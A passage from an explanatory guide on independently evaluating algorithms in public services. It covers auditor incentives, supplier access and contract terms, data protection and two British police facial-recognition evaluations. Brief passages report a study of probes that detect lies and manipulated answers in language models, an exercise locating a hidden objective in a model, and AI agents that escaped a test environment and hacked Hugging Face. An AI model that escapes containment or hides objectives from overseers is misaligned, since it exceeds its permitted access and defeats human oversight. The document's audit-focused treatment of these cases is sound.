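According to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations, the experiment covered 473 plants, 233 of which moved to a new system. Auditors were randomly assigned to those plants and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies re-measured a random selection of their results, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the plants cut their pollution.

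Because the plants received all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Much of it may have come from the re-measurement. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than fairness, because two honest evaluators can choose different fairness metrics. Even so, AI evaluation also has the problem of auditors who have both a reason and the freedom to skew their results.

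Brundage and colleagues list other sources of money, including insurers, regulators' funds and an industry levy, but they recommend none of them because the evidence is limited. They see insurers as natural payers, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That reasoning applies less well to the county, because an applicant who is wrongly refused benefits and never complains costs an insurer nothing.

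A pool is more promising for public bodies. Ten counties with similar systems could pay into one fund, and its manager could assign evaluators at random from those that had passed a sample task. Each county would give up its choice of evaluator and share the cost of running the fund, and random assignment would work only if there were enough competent evaluators. An institution that must act alone can at least copy the re-measurement. If two caseworkers from another county each relabeled the same random 150 of the 1,500 applications, at 20 minutes per file, the check would take about 100 hours in total. The institution should tell the evaluator from the start that the check will happen, but not which files it will cover.

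## Securing access, data and contract rights

The county has an evaluator and a signed test plan that involves running 1,500 applications through the system. It owns the application files and the decisions, but the supplier owns the model and often runs it on its own servers. The contract may not mention testing, or may forbid it. The supplier can refuse a test, or agree and then take four months to provide a login.

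Suppliers have some good reasons to be cautious about giving access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that people who could only send queries to a model have still extracted its training data and trained copies on its answers. Asking for "full access" therefore makes a refusal more likely. The county will do better to list each item it wants, along with the question that item would help it answer.

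| Item | Question it helps to answer | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on cases the evaluator chooses | How often is the system wrong, and for whom? | Supplier, though the institution can often run cases itself |
| Scores behind the outputs | Would another threshold work better? | Supplier, sometimes the institution |
| Model internals | Why does the system make a particular mistake? Did this answer really come from this model? | Supplier |
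| Logs | Which version handled each case, and what did staff see? | Either or both |
| Past cases with outcomes | Was the output right? | Institution |
| Documentation | What did the supplier build the system for, and how did it test it? | Supplier |
| Staff interviews | How do people really use the system, and what do the documents omit? | Both |

Evaluators call access to outputs alone "black-box", access to everything inside the model "white-box", and anything in between, such as access to scores, "grey-box". Goyal and colleagues cite some researchers who consider black-box access a necessary minimum and others who think it insufficient for a rigorous audit. They also mention an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data found the objective, but a team that could only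 send queries did not, though few institutions need to look for anything so well hidden.

### What access, queries and computing power contribute

Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model, more queries and more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job and varied all three resources, using the probe's number of parameters to represent computing power. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

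| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to this query, or to a different one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
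| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

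Hidden layers are the intermediate calculations between a model's input and its output. Seeing them reduced the average error in estimating the fairness gap by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A fairness gap of this kind is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

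The results were different for manipulation, where the simulated developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input, chosen to reverse the prediction while looking plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how well they separated manipulated answers from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With predictions alone, the probes stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output then raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Probes with full access therefore averaged about 0.69, which is better than guessing but hardly reliable, although the average includes probes with very few queries. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

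For detecting lies, nearly all the benefit of access came from one hidden layer. Access to the layer nearest the output added 0.13 on the same scale, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe without access to any hidden layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with access to one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. But a probe's score on familiar kinds of lies was a poor predictor of its score on new kinds. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, and more transcripts often lowered the score on other kinds.

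The first two tasks used artificial data with five inputs per case, so the exact numbers don't apply to a benefits system. The finding about computing power is also less relevant to the county, because its evaluator can calculate a gap on a laptop by subtracting one rate from another. The fairness probes had to learn to estimate the gap, using 1,155 other models whose true gaps were known.

The finding about queries matches the earlier sample-size calculations and should apply more widely. With 50 applications per group and rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20 percentage points either side of the measured gap. A supplier that allows only 100 test cases therefore rules out most useful fairness tests, even if it offers to show the evaluator its source code.

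### Bargaining with the supplier

Goyal and colleagues suggest treating access, data and computing power as partly interchangeable, which gives both sides something to negotiate with. The county could drop its request for the model's weights in return for 10,000 test cases a year and the raw score for each. The supplier would protect most of its secrets, and the county could still test criteria A and B with its caseworkers' labels.

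The county can also check for manipulated answers more cheaply than by looking inside the model. The evaluator can include in the test some recent applications that version 4.2 has already scored in live use, without telling the supplier which ones, and compare the new scores with the logged ones. A mismatch could mean that the supplier has set up a special version for the test, or that someone has changed a data feed. If the supplier can't explain the mismatch, the evaluator has a specific reason to ask to inspect the model's internals, perhaps at the supplier's office under a confidentiality agreement.

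The supplier may offer access on terms so narrow that the answers are of limited use. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI also asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

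The investigation still produced a 91-page analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing further that was important to its conclusions, except where noted. But for the period before July 7, readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report. A county that let its supplier choose which months to test would likewise have to rely on the supplier's account of the other months.

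Disputes over secrecy are easier to settle before an evaluation produces findings that someone wants to hide. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. One source said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. The county's contract could list what counts as secret, such as source code and weights, and state that error rates, sample sizes and descriptions of failures are never secret.

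### Clauses to obtain at purchase or renewal

Two public documents provide much of the contract wording. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document for public buyers and has no official status. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the clauses as a growing source of standards for private contracts too.

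Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), OMB memorandum M-25-22, binds US federal agencies. It covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from September 30, 2025, and older contracts if agencies exercise an option to renew or extend them after that date. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

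The last column below shows invented terms for the county.

| Right | EU model clauses | M-25-22 | County's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and testing | Once a year or after a substantial modification, with information, staff interviews and site access | Regular evaluation, for example every quarter | 10,000 test cases a year, with scores, starting within 10 working days of a request |
| Notice of changes | Updated documents at least with every substantial modification | Agencies should consider requiring notice before new AI features | 30 days' notice of any change that could alter an output |
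| Version pinning | None | None, but encourages a return to the old version if a new one fails | Each version available for 90 days after its replacement, and throughout any test |
| Logs | Supplier keeps those it controls for the whole contract, then hands them over; live access is optional | No specific term | Input, score, version and time for every case, kept for 24 months |
| Incident reports | Supplier must have a procedure for reporting serious incidents | No specific term | Report within three working days, including relevant faults at other customers |
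| Help with re-tests | Supplier must cooperate; buyer pays its reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach | Supplier must give the access and time needed | 40 hours of engineers' time a year, included in the price |
| Remedies | Supplier is in default if it misses the buyer's reasonable deadline for repairs | Encourages performance standards and incentives | Return to the last version that passed within five working days; no fees while the system is off; right to leave after 60 days |

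The EU model clauses give the buyer a strong formal right to audit. The buyer can send an independent auditor and publish the conclusions, and the supplier cannot suspend its obligations because of a dispute over its fee. But the audit checks whether the supplier has met its obligations under the clauses, and the template leaves blank the annex where the required accuracy should be stated. For this reason, Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the accuracy article "an empty shell". A buyer who signs without filling in the annex can send an auditor but has no accuracy figure to hold the supplier to.

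The county could put criteria A and B there, along with the sample and the calculation method. Criterion C measures whether caseworkers catch mistakes, which the supplier can't reasonably guarantee. The supplier may also object that error rates depend partly on who applies. One compromise is that if the system fails a criterion, the supplier must repair it and support a re-test but doesn't automatically owe damages.

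The EU clauses also define "substantial modification" narrowly, as a change that the supplier's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The supplier will usually be the first to judge whether a change qualifies, so an update it considers minor could increase refusals without anyone telling the county. The county's wording, "any change that could alter an output", avoids that judgement but will produce more notices, most of which will need no re-test.

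Version pinning means the supplier keeps a named version running unchanged for an agreed period. Without it, an update in the second month of a four-month test could leave the evaluator with results for two systems and too few cases to assess either. The supplier will want an exception for urgent security fixes, which is reasonable if it reports them the same day. If its product relies on another company's language model, the supplier can't promise to keep a version longer than that company does, so the county should ask before signing how long the model version will be available. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* also advises buyers to plan for version control and to put rollback and incident response procedures in the contract.

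M-25-22 is better than the EU clauses on test data. Agencies must use data they define themselves for independent evaluations, and the supplier should not have access to it, because it could then tune the system to the test. Keeping the data from the supplier is hard when the system runs on the supplier's servers, since every test case passes through them. The county can still withhold the labels, mix test cases in with ordinary work and draw new cases for each test. The memorandum lets agencies leave the testing to the supplier when that is most appropriate, but they must watch the testing closely and require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

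The memorandum is weaker on publication. It stops suppliers from forbidding an agency to share test results internally, but gives no right to publish them. The county has promised its evaluator the right to publish after 30 days, so its contract with the supplier must also allow publication. Otherwise, keeping to one contract could put the county in breach of the other.

Log retention also has to match the test plan. The county's evaluator will sample applications from the past 12 months. The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but keeping them only that long would lose half the sample period before the test began. Keeping logs for 24 months leaves time for delays. The EU clauses date from February 2025, before the 2026 amendments to the Act, so a lawyer should check them against the current text.

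### When the existing contract grants none of this

An institution midway through a five-year contract can still learn a lot from the records it already holds. Barcelona's audit used the agency's own records, without access to the supplier's ranking rules. The county can likewise sample past applications, have caseworkers decide the correct answers and compare them with the recommendations on file. This requires no new access to the model, although a lawyer should check whether the licence restricts testing or publishing the results. If the system doesn't save its recommendations, the county should start saving them now.

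Staff can also enter invented applications through the ordinary screen, if the licence allows it and the county can keep them out of the payment system. This is slow but manageable, since 600 applications at five minutes each take 50 hours. Entering the same 200 applications every month would partly make up for the missing notice of changes. If an update altered 2% of answers at random, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 answers changed. This check works only if the system normally gives the same answer to the same case.

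The next step is to ask the supplier for a voluntary test. It may agree if the county offers confidentiality for real secrets, a chance to correct facts, and results it can use to improve the product. Several counties asking together are harder to refuse, and one shared test takes less of the supplier's time than ten separate ones.

The county has more bargaining power when the supplier wants something, such as a renewal, a price increase or the sale of an extra module. It should start talks about a year before the contract ends, while it still has time to switch. If it waits until the last month, the supplier will know that the county can't leave. M-25-22 also tells agencies to seek terms on moving data and models to another supplier, which make a threat to leave more credible.

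If the supplier still refuses, the county has to decide whether the evidence it has is enough to defend using the system. It could have caseworkers record their own decision before they see the recommendation, or switch off refusal recommendations. A US federal agency has less choice, because it must stop a high-impact use that can't meet the minimum practices unless it gets a waiver.

### Personal data

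Benefit applications contain details of people's income, health and family circumstances. In the EU and the UK, the institution needs a legal basis under data protection law before it uses them in a test. Public bodies will usually rely on their public task, and companies on their legitimate interests. Consent is a poor choice, because someone who needs benefits may not feel free to refuse, and those who do refuse may differ from those who agree, which could bias the test. To use data on health or ethnicity, the institution must also meet a further legal condition. It should also record why testing is compatible with the purpose people gave their information for.

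US rules vary by sector. A hospital can generally use patient records to assess the quality of its care, but needs a written agreement with any outside evaluator that handles them. Vought requires federal agencies to involve their senior privacy official early. He also requires their contracts to ban suppliers from using non-public agency data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Under the EU clauses, a supplier can use the buyer's data only to perform the contract, unless the parties agree otherwise, and must destroy it on request. Both sets of terms also help keep test cases out of the next version's training data.

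An evaluator's independence can complicate its legal position. European law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. An evaluator that chooses its own method may still be a processor, but one that decides which people's data to use and how long to keep it may become a controller with duties of its own. The county and the evaluator should settle this in the test plan, so that the county can't later use instructions about data to steer the findings.

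The evaluator often needs less data than it first requests. Because the county's caseworkers decide the labels, the evaluator can do most of the analysis with only a case code, the system's score, the label and a note of whether the applicant needed an interpreter. It should also be able to open perhaps 50 randomly chosen complete files to check that the caseworkers labeled them carefully.

For those files, the county can set up a secure room, either a physical one or a locked-down computer workspace. The evaluator runs its analysis code there but can't copy records out. Before any table leaves, a county data officer checks it for details that could identify someone, such as a count of two people in a small village. This check must not be used to block unfavorable findings, so the officer could have two working days to object, on privacy grounds only, with every objection logged. The evaluator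 should also record a digital fingerprint of the dataset on the first day to reveal any later alteration.

### Testing for bias when nobody recorded the groups

Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors always knew which group each query belonged to. If the county wants to compare ethnic groups but has never asked applicants about ethnicity, it could survey a random sample, explain that the answers won't affect anyone's claim and store them separately from the case files. If a group makes up 15% of applicants, 80% of its members are eligible and half of those invited reply, the county would need to invite 10,000 applicants to get replies from 600 eligible members of that group. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't.

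Another method is to submit pairs of invented applications that differ in only one detail, such as a name associated with a particular group. This requires no personal data and shows whether that detail changes the recommendation, but it can miss indirect effects. For example, a system that ignores names but penalises short written answers could still disadvantage people with limited English.

Analysts in the United States often estimate race or ethnicity from surnames and addresses. This is cheap, but the mistakes tend to hide bias. Suppose two groups are the same size and the method assigns 20% of each to the other. If the mistakes are unrelated to the system's output, a true gap of 4 percentage points in false positive rates will appear as 2.4 points, and the system will seem to be within the county's 3-point limit when it is actually over it.

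The evaluator can correct for this if it knows how often the method is wrong, which it could learn from the people who answered the survey. Here it would divide the measured gap by 0.6, which brings the gap back to 4 points but also widens the confidence interval by about two-thirds. The county would therefore need a larger sample to reach a clear answer. In the EU, it would also need legal advice first, because an estimate of someone's ethnicity can itself count as sensitive data.

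## Two British evaluations of police facial recognition in use

In both cases below, the evaluators got the access they needed and finished their tests, but difficulties arose once the results were in. Police chiefs tightened a national search tool after a test found bias, then loosened it again a month later, and the data protection regulator did not hear about the bias for more than a year. Essex Police commissioned two tests of its live facial recognition cameras, and their results seemed to contradict each other.

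### The Police National Database search tool

British police use the Police National Database to identify people from images after a crime. An officer submits a picture, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the face search began in 2013 and that police run about 25,000 searches a month. The algorithm comes from the company Cognitec, and the Home Office updated it in 2021.

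Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men. In winter 2023 the department commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL).

For the evaluation described in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mainly actors and extras. London's Metropolitan Police had collected the photographs in 2022. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. The database contained the right person in 3,513 searches. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match above the threshold in those searches was a false positive.

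| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

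Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 found about seven more true matches in every hundred, but nearly all the added false positives came from searches for Asian and Black people. At 0.80, the tool produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, a ratio quoted in press reports. That ratio is unreliable because the white women's rate is based on very few errors. At lower thresholds the ratio falls, to about 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70, but the gap between the two groups' rates grows from 10 percentage points at 0.80 to 57 at 0.70, so a reader who knows only the ratio could conclude that the lowest threshold is the fairest.

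The Home Office said that at the setting police use, the tool returned the true match in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In NPL's results, the tool reached that figure only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The published rates of 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people may therefore be close to the operational rates or far below them. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. In its summary, the Home Office said only that the tool was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

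A false match harms the person whose database photograph is wrongly returned, because that person may become a suspect. How often this happens to each group also depends on whom the police search for. NPL recalculated its results on the assumption that police search for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests used, but 9% of the people wrongly returned as the top result at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the people wrongly returned. The real shares will differ, because the test database held equal numbers from each group and the national one presumably does not.

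The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many CCTV stills. NPL warned that police might have to adjust the threshold for poorer images.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey show that the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

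That is a serious loss if the missing matches were correct, and the forces had a reasonable case for asking for a review. But the two percentages don't show how many were correct. Three-quarters of the searches that used to return a match now returned none, while in NPL's test even the move from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches. Either many of the old leads had pointed to the wrong person, or CCTV stills of the right person score much lower than good photographs do. Police could have found out by checking 400 of the searches that returned a match only at the lower setting, which would have given the share of correct matches to within about five percentage points.

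The council could also have chosen a setting between the two. On NPL's photographs, a threshold of 0.85 kept 97.4% of true matches with a false positive rate of 0.2%, and the remaining differences between groups were too small to confirm with the test. The database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the company was already selling version 5.9. A Cognitec manager told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). This is a supplier's claim about its own product, but the Home Office could have asked NPL to check it by running version 5.9 on the same photographs.

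In spring 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" facial searches and to check images against the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Police chiefs had known about the bias for about six months by then.

The Home Office published the results on December 4, 2025, about 15 months after police chiefs heard them. At 25,000 searches a month, police ran roughly 350,000 between the council's reversal and publication. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

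The Home Office replied that the algorithm never makes a decision. A trained user compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and both must look for other evidence. These are real safeguards, but NPL did not test them, and the Home Office gave no figure for how often reviewers reject a wrong match. The software selects similar-looking faces, which are the hardest for people to tell apart.

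By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The elected commissioners who oversee the police said that any harm had been avoided "more by luck than design", in a statement quoted by the technology news site DIGIT. A few months later, Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after face-search software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. They do not say whether the search used the national database.

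The Home Office had also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers it, and the Home Office says police can run the algorithm at settings with no significant difference between groups. In December 2025 the department planned to test the new algorithm in operation in early 2026, and police kept using the old one in the meantime. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter, with help from the Forensic Science Regulator, and expected the work to begin by the end of March 2026. The inspectorate had recently told forces to use the tool more, which made it an awkward choice.

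### Essex Police's live cameras

Essex Police uses facial recognition cameras on a van to scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watchlist of about 2,000 people, such as suspects and missing children. If a match scores above a set threshold, an operator checks it and officers may stop the person. The force began in August 2024 with software from the Israeli company Corsight and has kept the threshold at 55 since then.

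At first the force relied heavily on claims from its supplier, Corsight. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's own review of the system's effects on different groups, repeats Corsight's figures from a US government laboratory. These put the false match rate at 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for white women. The document describes the difference of 0.0006 as the smallest of any algorithm in that test, but the rate for Black women is more than twice the rate for white women. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the laboratory held no information to support Corsight's accuracy figures or its claim to be the least biased.

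An earlier version of the assessment had taken a threshold of 0.6 from NPL's test of another company's product, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so that figure was not evidence about Corsight's performance. A small test that the force ran with its own officers in July 2024 produced no false positives at a threshold of 45.

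Essex then commissioned outside tests. In February 2025, researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested Corsight's software on 2022 video of volunteers, as its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains.

| | Cambridge field trial | NPL test |
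|---|---|---|
| People | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Footage | Live cameras in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Recordings from four days in London and one in Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| Passes per person | Not in the force's summary | About 10 |
| Software | The system Essex was using; version not in the force's summary | Corsight Apollo 4 |
| True positive rate at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
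| Black people's rate minus white people's rate | About 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Verdict on differences between ethnic groups | Significant | Not significant |

This bias is different from the one in the national database. The main finding was that, among people on the watchlist, Black people were more likely to trigger an alert than white people, and men were more likely to than women. Matt Bland, a criminologist and one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that this "warrants further investigation". The disparity means that enforcement falls more heavily on one group and that a missing white child is less likely to be found, though some people may see no injustice in police catching someone they are lawfully looking for.

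False alerts were very rare in both tests. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force's summary of the results, overstates them in saying that neither test found evidence of a disparity in false alerts. Four of the six people whom the system misidentified in the Cambridge trial were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. If errors were unrelated to race, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. In NPL's test, only three volunteers triggered false alerts at a threshold of 55, too few for any comparison. At 45, the false positive rate was 3.5% for Black volunteers and 0.1% for white volunteers.

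These rates come from a watchlist of 180,000 faces, and false alerts become rarer as the list gets shorter. For Black women, who had the highest rate at 55, NPL's figures imply about one false alert per 12,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,800. National police guidance suggests keeping the rate below one per 1,000. The force can therefore fairly say that the risk is low for everyone, but it can't say that everyone faces the same risk.

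### Why the two tests disagreed

The two verdicts differ more than the evidence does. Calculated from NPL's standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for its 3.2-point gap runs from about 1 point in white people's favour to 7 points in Black people's favour. The gap is therefore not statistically significant, but if Essex had required proof that it was under 5 points, the result would have been inconclusive.

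Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a gap. At another threshold in NPL's results, 40, Black volunteers' rate was again 3.2 points above white volunteers' rate, but this time the differences between ethnic groups were significant. Individual volunteers' rates varied less at this threshold, so the test could measure the gap more precisely.

The result also depends on which groups are compared. NPL compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once and found no significant difference (p = 0.15, meaning that differences this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time). Comparing only Black men (94.3%) with white men (86.5%) gives a gap of 7.8 points with a standard error of about 2.5, which would normally count as significant. Picking the highest and lowest groups after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence, but even after a crude correction for the 15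 possible pairs, p is about 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

Part of that gap may come from the weather or the street. More of the Black volunteers attended on July 28, when the software recognised 93% of people, compared with 84% on its worst day. NPL says this contributed to the differences between groups.

Repeated passes may also explain the disagreement, because passes by the same person are not independent. NPL therefore calculated a rate for each volunteer and compared those rates. If it had treated the nearly 4,000 passes as independent, the standard error of the 3.2-point gap would have fallen from about 2.1 points to 1.2, making the gap clearly significant.

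The Cambridge result must also depend on repeated passes or on some statistical adjustment. With 188 actors, a quarter of them Black, and one pass each, a 10-point gap would have a standard error of about 8 points. A comparison of the two reports should therefore consider whether the Cambridge analysis accounted for repeated passes by the same person. If it did not, its result is less certain than it looks.

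The conditions also differed greatly. NPL's footage came from bright summer days, the watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video, and the volunteers knew not to look down at their phones. The Cambridge actors walked past the cameras in February, and the system recognised only about half of them. The gap between groups can be larger when a system misses many people. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, an advantage that raises one group's recognition rate from 50% to 60% would raise it from 88% to only about 92%. A 10-point gap in Chelmsford and a gap of 3 or 4 points in NPL's footage could therefore reflect the same underlying difference.

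### The pause and the return to 55

Essex stopped its deployments on August 26, 2025. Jennings attributes the pause to three false alerts in nine days in one part of a document and to the Cambridge results in another. The force's summary mentions only the Cambridge results. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, which draws on a company announcement, attributes the pause to an audit by the ICO. That audit took place in November, so it is the least likely explanation. The other two explanations may both be true.

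The three false alerts had different causes. One came from a tiny image that the system should have rejected. Another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third compared a passer-by with a side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46, so no threshold under discussion would have prevented it. Corsight then raised the minimum image sizes, which should prevent the first error but not necessarily the third.

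Corsight also changed the algorithm after seeing the Cambridge results and told the force that the update had reduced the disparity. NPL's report names only "Apollo 4" and does not mention the change. The force's list of evaluations shows that NPL did its testing in May 2025, before the pause, and includes no re-test of the updated software. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the force had "sought further academic assessment" after working with the supplier, but did not say who had assessed what. The published evidence that the update worked therefore comes from Corsight itself.

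Essex consulted its data ethics committee, an independent local body, which told it not to favour one report over the other. It also consulted Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, who advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, or above 55. Taylor said that lowering it to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7% but also raise false alarms by 0.23%, which was "not necessarily" worth it. Taylor's office had helped to commission the NPL test. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but a statistician with no stake in either report would have been better placed to judge between them.

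The percentages in that advice are also hard to compare, because one applies to wanted people and the other to everyone who walks past. They appear to be based on NPL's watchlist of 180,000, which is about 90 times as long as a typical Essex list. Before the pause, the force had scanned about 2.6 million faces and received 350 correct alerts. On NPL's figures, with a threshold of 51 the force would have found about seven more wanted or missing people over that period, but would also have received about 66 more false alerts.

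That supports keeping 55. But by NPL's figures, Essex should have had about 50 false alerts at 55, and it recorded four. If the estimate of extra false alerts at 51 is too high by the same factor, there would have been only about five extra. The force could measure this by rerunning each day's footage at 51 before it deletes the watchlist. It did something similar after its first false alert in October 2024, when a rerun at 40 flagged four more people who appeared to be on the list.

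Essex Police said the Cambridge researchers had suggested a threshold below 55. The force said it had favoured neither report, but it kept the threshold at 55, which it described as equitable, and so in practice followed NPL's conclusion.

Deployments resumed in April 2026. By the end of July the force had scanned about 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and made 57 arrests, with no false alerts. This is weak evidence that the repairs worked, because at the old rate of four false alerts per 2.6 million faces, there was a 58% chance of seeing none.

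There is even less evidence on record about the bias that Cambridge found. Essex now reviews alerts, stops and their outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity, and its analysis of earlier deployments found no disparity. But these reviews cover only people who triggered an alert. Nobody knows which people on the watchlist passed the cameras without triggering one, and the force does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. Sending volunteers past the cameras again, with the updated software running, would show directly whether the bias remains.

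The officers' trial in July 2024 was far too limited to show whether Essex's system treated groups equally. The campaign group Big Brother Watch overlooked this trial when it said that the force had deployed a system it "had not even tested". The ICO's audit was more favourable and found a reasonable level of assurance that the force complied with data protection law.

### Acting on a bad result

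Both cases could have gone better if someone had decided the next steps before the results arrived. The test plan could include a timetable like this invented example.

| Step | Who is responsible | Deadline after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to stop, restrict or continue | The official with authority to stop the system | 5 working days |
| Tell the regulator about the result and the decision | The data protection officer | 10 working days |
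| Publish the result, the threshold and the decision | The institution, or the evaluator if the institution does not | 30 days |
| Test the repaired system | An outside evaluator | Before unrestricted use resumes |
| Lift a restriction | An official outside the unit that uses the system, with written reasons | Only after new evidence |

The last row matters most for the national database. The forces that wanted more leads could explain what they had lost under the higher threshold, but they were poorly placed to decide whether the harm to other people was acceptable. An official outside the forces could have kept the higher threshold for ordinary cases, allowed the lower one for cases such as murders and missing children, and asked for the evidence that was lacking within two months.

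A publication deadline also has to allow for legitimate delays, since an evaluator may need a few weeks to correct errors and a police force may have to protect a live investigation. Neither reason would normally justify a delay of 15 months. Even Essex, which published both reports in full, did so more than a year after the Cambridge trial, and the public learned of the pause from the ICO's audit nearly seven months after the pause began. Secrecy about the threshold is even harder to defend, because Essex publishes its own and it is difficult to see how an offender could use the number.

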